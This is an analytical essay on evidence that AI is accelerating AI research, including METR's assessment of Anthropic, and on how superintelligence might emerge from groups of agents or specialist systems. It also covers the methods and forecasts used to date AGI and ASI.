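In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, though a model may be a poor judge of whether it or a person was leading.

The share also gives little idea of the speed-up. Under the bottleneck formula, if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from Claude helping people with the work they lead.

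Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had objected that Anthropic's earlier reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

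OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the system needs a fair amount of supervision.

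Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two papers are a tiny sample, the models are no longer the newest, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents failed in judgment rather than engineering, as proponents of the sequential view would expect.

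Other tests fit this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models usually beat people who get 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but have low success rates on complex debugging. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this is weak evidence about research because AI may write longer programs.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

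The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company. Their access included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking everything into account, METR estimated that progress had sped up about twofold, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

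This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's August statement. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved at the same time without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. AI may not explain all of the difference METR found. METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

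If that is right, research itself must have sped up by more than the headline figure. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about three times as fast as before to double total progress without faster growth in computing power. Those rates describe the whole field rather than Anthropic, so the estimate is rough.

Anthropic's staff reported a much bigger effect. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered without much thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's overall pace. But under the bottleneck formula, both figures could be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast overall.

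The interviews suggested that AI mostly assists people and does little research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. Any acceleration so far has therefore come before AGI, with people still making the most important contributions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the loop needs an AGI to start.

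Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also doesn't simply accept Anthropic's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

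The measurement also has problems. Infobae notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in its views on bottlenecks, which changed several times during the investigation.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), doubts that AI progress is accelerating, partly because models' scores on OpenAI's tests based on real research tasks look flat. Mowshowitz replies to this kind of skepticism that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. He thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant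 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post based on public models, also find rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, but say the improvement is getting harder to measure.

Unreleased models are only a partial answer to Naam, because METR's index covers "well-specified" tasks, whose results are easy to check. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on one such task in AI research, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Progress on tasks like this could double while progress in research judgment, or in learning an ordinary job, stayed the same. In the three-domain example, that determines whether AGI arrives in year 1.5 or year 2.

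## Superintelligence from groups of agents or specialist systems

The three-domain example follows a single system that has to reach every level itself. A superhuman system could also be made of parts that aren't superhuman, or aren't even AGIs. Many systems at or below the human level could form a group that outperforms any group of people. Or specialist systems could each master a few domains and together cover nearly all of them.

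### Four pathways that can combine

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI:

- Developers keep scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power.
- Researchers find a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or training procedure.
- Many AGI agents work together and are superintelligent as a group.
- AI systems help to improve AI, in a loop of recursive self-improvement.

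None of these pathways blocks the others. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several at once, though at different speeds, and think that gains on one may boost the rest. More computing power, for example, allows both bigger models and more agents, and the extra agents can search for new paradigms. If scaling reaches a limit, companies will probably put more effort into new paradigms, which makes ASI less dependent on any single pathway.

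Nobody has measured how strongly the four pathways reinforce each other, and they compete for the same chips. In this account, all four start from AGI, and even a superintelligent group comes after AGI because its members are AGIs.

### What a group of AGIs could do

A group of AGIs could be very large. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times larger in a decade. Genewein and colleagues point out that for every AI system developers can run today, they could then run more systems than there are people. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, amounted to ASI.

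The argument that a large group of human-level agents would be superintelligent isn't that strong if "human-level" means the median person, since a billion people who know no physics won't solve an open physics problem. The group needs members that can become experts. With AI, only one member has to become an expert, because developers can train one copy as a physicist and then run as many copies of it as their chips allow.

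Copies of an AI system can also share what they learn more directly than people can. If a thousand copies each spend a day in a different hospital, developers could combine the resulting changes to their parameters so that every copy benefits from all thousand days. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of what another agent saw and did isn't always enough to learn how to make decisions.

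Division of labor helps when a problem is too big for one system's working memory, since each agent can handle part of it. In human organizations, collective intelligence seems to depend on people working in parallel and on the variety that comes from specialization. Copies of one model are ideal for parallel work. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether the copies can also be varied enough to achieve more together than separately.

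The group also needs a way to decide who does what. People usually rely on layers of managers, because no boss can talk to ten thousand employees. An AI manager could talk to all of them, so a large AI company might need hardly any hierarchy. Alternatively, agents could trade services, with prices and auctions directing each job to whoever does it best for the money. Genewein and colleagues expect both arrangements to be possible and ask which will arise in which situations.

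### AGI as a patchwork

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea one stage earlier, arguing that AGI itself may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In the paper's example, one agent takes a request for a financial report and splits it up, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary that none of the four could have produced alone.

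The case for expecting a patchwork is mainly economic. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper systems that are good enough, and a market of specialized agents develops. Standard protocols let agents find and use each other's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think the timing depends on how cheaply companies can connect agents and substitute them for human work. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but general ability could emerge quickly if it becomes almost free, perhaps when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks.

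People might not notice at first if a network of agents became generally intelligent, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. They also suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

A patchwork can only fill gaps that its members don't all share. Suppose one agent is at level 3 in mathematics and −1 in software, another is the reverse, and both are at −2 in continual learning. If every task goes to the better agent, the pair is at level 3 in mathematics and software but still at −2 in continual learning. This is a serious problem for the patchwork hypothesis if nearly all current models lack continual learning. The pair could improve by keeping good shared notes, but that would be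 a new ability of the group rather than a skill one agent already had.

People can fill such gaps too. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, since AGI or even ASI may be easy to reach if people do whatever the machines can't. They would still count a mixed group as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work, and people only do narrow jobs for them.

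Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, are less concerned with separating AGI from superintelligence. They also expect that AGI may come from societies of agents rather than a single mind, but the networks they consider also include people. They compare the change to earlier transitions in the history of life, from the first multicellular organisms to human culture, which they describe as highly social. According to *Agent networks*, Neely's (2026) commentary on the essay, they attribute a network's intelligence to the rules, procedures and feedback that connect its members, and say that a well-arranged group of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

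An earlier paper, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), goes further and says that the intelligence explosion is "already here", partly in the way people and AI systems work together. That claim depends on a broad definition of superintelligence, under which a university with a library and a computer center would have qualified decades ago, since it could do things that no person or machine could do alone.

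ASI could come before AGI through a patchwork of limited agents, but only if people judge the two by different units. For example, someone might use "AGI" for a single model and "ASI" for a group, since Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow an ASI to consist of millions of instances. The patchwork could then become an ASI before any single model became an AGI.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

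Superintelligence could also come from specialist systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing superintelligence as a mind with goals of its own. He focuses instead on the systems AI developers actually build, which perform tasks such as translation. He expects these to grow into "comprehensive AI services", a collection that covers nearly every task at a superintelligent level.

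The most important service is developing new services. When someone needs a task done that no existing system can do, the development service designs, trains and tests a system for it, then improves it after release. AI research is also made up of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over. This is Drexler's version of recursive self-improvement, in which many separate tools speed up the research and no system rewrites itself.

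Drexler also thinks people could build powerful self-modifying agents but would have little reason to, because the services would already do everything they wanted. If such agents did appear, it would probably be in a world that already had superintelligent abilities. On this view, superintelligence would come before AGI if "AGI" means an independent agent, as it does in OpenAI's charter.

The services model still requires generality. Drexler equates general intelligence with the general ability to develop new capabilities, so in his model the development process is general. That process would have to turn a vague request, such as to run a hospital better, into something a system can learn. It would face the same scarce examples and slow feedback as anyone trying to train a single model for the job. The services model explains how superintelligence could exist without a superintelligent agent,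 but it doesn't make the hardest tasks easier to learn.

Drexler's picture has held up only partly since 2019. As he expected, companies mostly use AI agents as tools for tasks people give them. But companies didn't have to build a separate system for each service, because a single language model can translate, write code and argue about politics.

### Adaptable specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, propose giving up AGI as a goal. They argue that people aren't general, since evolution made them good at what they needed to survive, and that people can't see how much they are missing. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other people, because an ordinary computer can easily beat him.

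Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is an intelligence that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns rather than by how many tasks it has mastered.

Goldfeder and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring specialist systems. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method has to make assumptions that suit some problems and not others. Training one model on many tasks can also make it worse at each of them, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. They conclude that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

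Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that given enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. That is true, but AGI doesn't require solving every possible problem.

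Their theorem has the same limitation, because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no structure that a learner could use. The tasks people care about have a lot in common. For example, reading helps with law, medicine and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, and how often they do is an empirical question. AlphaFold supports their view, but general-purpose models have beaten professional persuaders without special training, which counts against it.

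SAI defines generality by what a system can learn. An SAI could fail a test for AGI, because it wouldn't have to match the median person at most tasks at any given time. But it would have to be able to surpass people at any task they can do, which is a broader requirement than AGI's "most". It would also have to learn quickly, which is one of the weakest abilities of current systems. The definition sets no time limit for adapting, so two people could agree on how fast a system learns and still disagree about whether it is an SAI.

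### Societies of specialist models

Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, describe in more detail how specialists might work together. They propose small language models that are each superhuman in one domain. Developers would start from an explicit description of the domain, such as a map of medical facts and how they relate, or a formal language for proofs, and use it to generate reliable exercises for training the model. The aim is to teach the model how the domain works, rather than hoping it picks this up from a huge amount of internet text.

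A small general-purpose model would serve as the front end. If someone asked it to evaluate a new drug, it would send the legal questions to a legal model and the chemical questions to a biochemistry model, and the two specialists would reconcile their findings. Developers could replace one specialist without retraining the others, and because each query would use only a few small models, the system would need much less energy. Belova and colleagues expect that adding more specialists would bring such a society closer to the breadth of AGI, which would make a single giant AGI unnecessary.

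In this design, coordinating the experts takes general ability, and the front-end model may need more of it than "small" suggests. To send a question about a drug to the right experts, it has to identify the question's legal side. If the biochemistry and legal experts use "safe" in different senses, some part of the system has to detect the difference. A receptionist can direct patients to the right department without knowing much medicine, but combining five departments' opinions into one diagnosis requires understanding all of them fairly well.

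The method also needs an explicit description of each domain. Belova and colleagues say that current models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where rigorous concepts already exist, and they want to build similar concepts for other fields. This seems feasible for drug interactions but much harder for deciding whom to hire. Without such descriptions, the society would be superhuman mainly where AI is already strong.

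### How performance changes with more agents

The usual objection to all these proposals is that working together has drawbacks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured them by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program collects their results. In a centralized team, they report to a coordinator, and in a decentralized team, they talk to each other. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct communication between agents. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, all with the same tools, instructions and total computing power.

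The table shows some of the results. The last column applies each change to an imaginary single agent that scores 40%.

| Task | Type of team | Change from a single agent | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralized | +80.8% | 72% |
| Web research | Decentralized | +9.2% | 44% |
| Step-by-step planning in a game | All four types | −39% to −70% | 24% to 12% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts, so this result supports the example that Tomašev and colleagues use. Planning is harder to split because each step depends on the ones before it. A single agent has its whole history in one place, while a team loses some information when its members compress it into messages. The agents also share a fixed budget, so handling each other's messages leaves them less for reasoning.

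Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already scored more than about 45%. If this pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful on any given task, though harder tasks will keep appearing. By the researchers' measure, errors along the way grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold in centralized ones, where a coordinator could catch them.

Individual results varied a lot around these averages. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37% of the differences in performance, though it correctly predicted the best type of team for 87% of the combinations they had held back. Because the budget was fixed, the study tests whether a team uses a given amount of computing power better than one agent does. It doesn't directly test the scenarios in which superintelligence comes from a group, because people who expect a superintelligent group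 expect it to have vastly more computing power than any one agent could use.

Adding more agents doesn't always help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains level off or reverse as developers add agents. Researchers have attributed this to repeated work, a lack of variety and the growing effort of coordination. If every agent has to communicate with every other, 10 agents need 45 connections and 1,000 agents need 499,500. A coordinator reduces this to one connection per agent, but it then has to understand 1,000 reports.

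Human organizations have coordination problems too, usually worse ones, because people communicate slowly and change jobs. To count as superintelligent, a group of AI agents only has to outperform large groups of people, so it could waste most of its effort and still qualify. Coordination problems are a good reason to doubt that a billion agents would achieve a billion times as much as one, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a group of agents could be superintelligent.

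### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can share errors that voting can't correct, a weakness that groups of people mostly avoid. Suppose 101 agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose the agents are copies of one model and share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 30% of questions. Each can still be right 60% of the time overall, but the majority can't be right more than 70% of the time, however many copies vote.

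The same thing happens when agents estimate a quantity and average their answers. If their errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, N agents are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 100 copies are equivalent to 4.8 independent estimates, and a billion copies are equivalent to 5. Getting a sixth requires a different model or different data. This is a reason to prefer the mixed networks of Tomašev and colleagues to a huge group of clones. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may also share many errors.

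Copies do much better when there is a way to identify a right answer other than by voting. If one attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof, and a computer can find it among the failures. But if the proof needs an idea that the model never comes up with, all 500 attempts will fail.

Large groups of copies should therefore be most useful for problems that people can divide and computers can check. Genewein and colleagues cite one such case, in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Such groups would make AI's capabilities even more uneven.

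### The port of Bun

AI can do a large project quickly when the project suits it. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026, AI translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in under two weeks. Bun had roughly 500,000 lines of code. A programmer who translated 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years.

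By that measure, matching the port in two weeks would take at least 70 programmers, even if they lost no time to coordination. A real team of 70 would probably take much longer, since they would have to agree on conventions and fix the places where their parts didn't fit together.

But people had already done much of the hardest part. They had decided what Bun should do, designed it, built a working version and then decided that a port was worthwhile. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the translators could compare the two whenever they were unsure. Few big projects start with a finished example of the result. Genewein and colleagues mention the port only in passing and don't say how much people guided or corrected the work, so the port is better evidence of speed than of independence.

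A harder test would be to give a group of agents two weeks to design a replacement for Bun that programmers preferred. The agents could still divide up the coding, but they would also have to decide what to build, and they couldn't check those decisions against an existing program.

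## What each view implies for timelines

On the sequential view, a forecaster estimates a date for AGI and adds a gap to get a date for ASI. On the continuum view, both are points on one scale, so a forecaster extends the trend and estimates when it will reach each point. On the parallel view, a forecaster estimates a date for each important ability and how closely those dates are linked.

### Adding a gap to a date

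Adding the median gap between AGI and superintelligence to the median date for AGI usually doesn't give the median date for superintelligence, though the same calculation works with averages. (An event is as likely to happen before its median date as after it.)

In this invented forecast, AGI has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 12. The gap from AGI to ASI has a 60% chance of lasting 1 year and a 40% chance of lasting 11. Adding the medians, 2 years and 1 year, suggests a median of 3 years to ASI. Whether that is right depends on how the length of the gap correlates with the time to AGI.

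| Relationship | ASI within 3 years | ASI within 13 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 84% | 13 years |
| Early AGI always means a short gap | 60% | 60% | 3 years |
| Late AGI always means a short gap | 20% | 100% | 13 years |

The average time to ASI is 11 years in every row, but the median jumps by ten years.

Real forecasts are lopsided too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading AI company by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The 50% and 90% dates are about ten times as far apart as the 10% and 50% dates.

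The project's model mostly behaves like the second row, because some of the assumptions that make automation arrive earlier also speed up what follows. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, isn't sure this is correct. He suggests that if automation comes late, companies will have so many chips by then that progress could become extremely fast, as in the third row.

### Extrapolating one scale

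A forecaster who extends a single trend still has to decide which point on it counts as AGI. One old method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does and predict when computers will match it. Hans Moravec used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train a brain-like system and had a median forecast of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record, though Moravec's first prediction was wrong.

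The same growth rate then determines both dates, so if AGI arrives earlier or later than expected, ASI does too. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the best AI at 161 on Epoch's capability index, rising by 15 points a year. Suppose AGI required a score of 180 and ASI a score of 210, both invented for illustration. AGI would arrive after about 15 months and ASI two years later. If the growth rate doubled, AGI would arrive after about 8 months and ASI one year later.

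Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, a median may not help much with decisions, because errors in the growth rate compound. Effective compute will be about ten million times larger in a decade if it grows fivefold a year, and about ten trillion times larger if it grows twentyfold. Dates are less sensitive to the growth rate, since a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years at the slower rate and 4.6 at the faster one. The warning therefore matters more for predictions of what AI will be able to do in 2036 than for predictions of when it will pass a fixed level.

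### A date for each ability

On the parallel view, a timeline requires more than good forecasts for each ability. Suppose someone gives each of ten abilities an 80% chance of reaching human level by 2030 and a 20% chance of being superhuman by then.

| How the ten dates are linked | All ten at the human level by 2030 | At least one superhuman by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11% | 89% |
| All move together | 80% | 20% |

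Forecasters still need to know whether a delay in one ability makes delays in the others more likely. Studies of the common factor in AI test scores don't provide that correlation.

The forecast date for AGI can also move later while superhuman abilities arrive sooner. In the three-domain example, if learning on the job improves by half a level a year, AGI under the every-domain rule arrives in year 4 instead of year 2. If software meanwhile gains three levels a year instead of two, AI matches a large group of expert programmers after 8 months instead of 12. Someone who followed only the AGI date would think AI progress had slowed.

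Something similar happened between April 2025 and January 2026, when Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to the start of 2035 and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to the end of 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). During roughly the same period, Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, and within nine months was earning more than $2.5 billion a year from it. But the forecasts changed largely because the forecasters had corrected their model, so this isn't a clean example of some abilities advancing faster than others.

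Some newspapers also exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. The most likely year can be much earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

Timelines under the parallel view also require cost forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, an AI run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Superhuman mathematics could become cheap enough for almost anyone to use even if AGI never arrived.

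### METR's time horizon

A widely used scale for AI agents is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve that relates an AI's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. A curve of this kind has the formula:

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^k

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. H doesn't measure how long the AI works, since an AI might take minutes to finish a task that takes a person all day.

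If H is 16 hours and k is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. It has a 99% chance on tasks of about ten minutes. The 80% horizon is more relevant to replacing employees than the 50% horizon, because an agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes. By May, METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview but warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where an AI fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the AI fails, and its longest tasks are now too easy. Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to do each one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically have given up measuring horizons by 2027.

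The scale is also hard to turn into a date. Suppose today's best AI had an 80% horizon of four hours and needed one of a working year, or 2,000 hours, to replace a company's programmers. That is about nine doublings:

| Length of each doubling | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 3 years |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 2 years |
| 4 months at first, then 10% longer each time | 4.5 years |

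If the pace holds steady, requiring three working years instead of one would add only about six months. The shape of the trend matters much more, and people disagree about it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Model because changing only its assumption about this shape could move the predicted date for automating coding from 2028 to 2049. It suggests relying on more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up people's work.

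Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used that approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to twentyfold speed. On these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation at about May 2028.

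Forecasts based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have unconsciously favored values that fit their existing views.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project avoids a single date for AGI and forecasts a series of milestones.

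| Milestone | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all of a leading AI company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can replace all of its researchers too, with judgment as good as the best one's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work |
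| ASI | Is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

None of these is AGI, if AGI means matching the median human at most tasks. The first three require only the abilities used in AI research, while the fourth requires much more than median ability. This order is closer to the parallel view than to the usual sequence of AGI, then ASI, because AI becomes superhuman at research before anyone checks whether it is general.

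The project's charts use "AGI" for TED-AI, whereas Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) counts both TED-AI and the superhuman AI researcher as superintelligence. A forecast of AGI in 2027 and a forecast of superintelligence in 2027 could therefore refer to the same event.

The gap between the first two milestones depends on what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If AI has good taste when it automates coding, the gap is short. The gap is longer if taste improves slowly, or if faster coding doesn't help much because experiments still have to wait for chips.

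After that, the model's timeline depends mainly on whether better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. It does in 38% of the simulations, but in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer. New chips also contribute, so the time from superhuman AI researcher to ASI ranges from months to much longer if progress has to wait for more computing power.

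Lifland has also estimated the gap directly. The model gave a 26% chance that ASI would arrive within one year of the automated coder, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could automate chip production and the wider economy. His median gap was therefore less than three years, measured from automated coding rather than AGI. In August, the AI Futures Project slowed the model's takeoff somewhat to allow for the time it takes to train a new system before an improvement becomes useful.

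The project calculates general abilities only very roughly from research abilities. This is a serious weakness, because TED-AI and ASI depend on how far skill at AI research carries over to other tasks. Forecasters can also disagree in opposite directions about the earlier and later milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his forecast for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later.

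### How the dates changed in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They also moved their medians for TED-AI about 1.5 years earlier. They made these changes mainly because progress on coding tasks was faster than they had expected.

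Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made a much bigger change to their forecasts in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Lifland's earlier median for the AI researcher alone was around 2030.

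| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is less independent than it seems, because all of them rely heavily on evidence about one company. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic had it remove could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and its creators haven't worked out why it was wrong. This error is a good reason both to change the forecast and to distrust a precise new one. Filtering the simulations by a second estimate, for May 2026, moves the February date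 later.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Most other forecasters expect AGI later, but they are often forecasting something different. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and a group of people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for weaker and stronger forms of AGI. The Metaculus dates here are from July 2026.

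| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | All occupations become fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, strong forecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
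| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set that includes robotics | October 2032 |

Subtracting one row from another doesn't give the time between AGI and ASI. A machine that outperformed people at every task would already be a superintelligence by many definitions, so the first row is at least as much a forecast of ASI as of AGI. The two Metaculus dates are both for AGI, yet they are about four years apart, which is longer than Lifland's median gap between automated coding and ASI.

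The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Its experts put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. In a separate 2026 report on AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The dates from AI Impacts are hard to reconcile. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), attributes the 69-year difference partly to the time it takes to put AI to use. But the question, as the AI Futures Project words it, is when occupations become "automatable", which doesn't require anyone to automate them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. The answers seem to depend heavily on the wording.

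### Problems with the methods

Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. The median survey estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in one year. Metaculus forecasts have dropped from about 50 years away to about five. Language models wrote most of the review, with people directing and checking the work.

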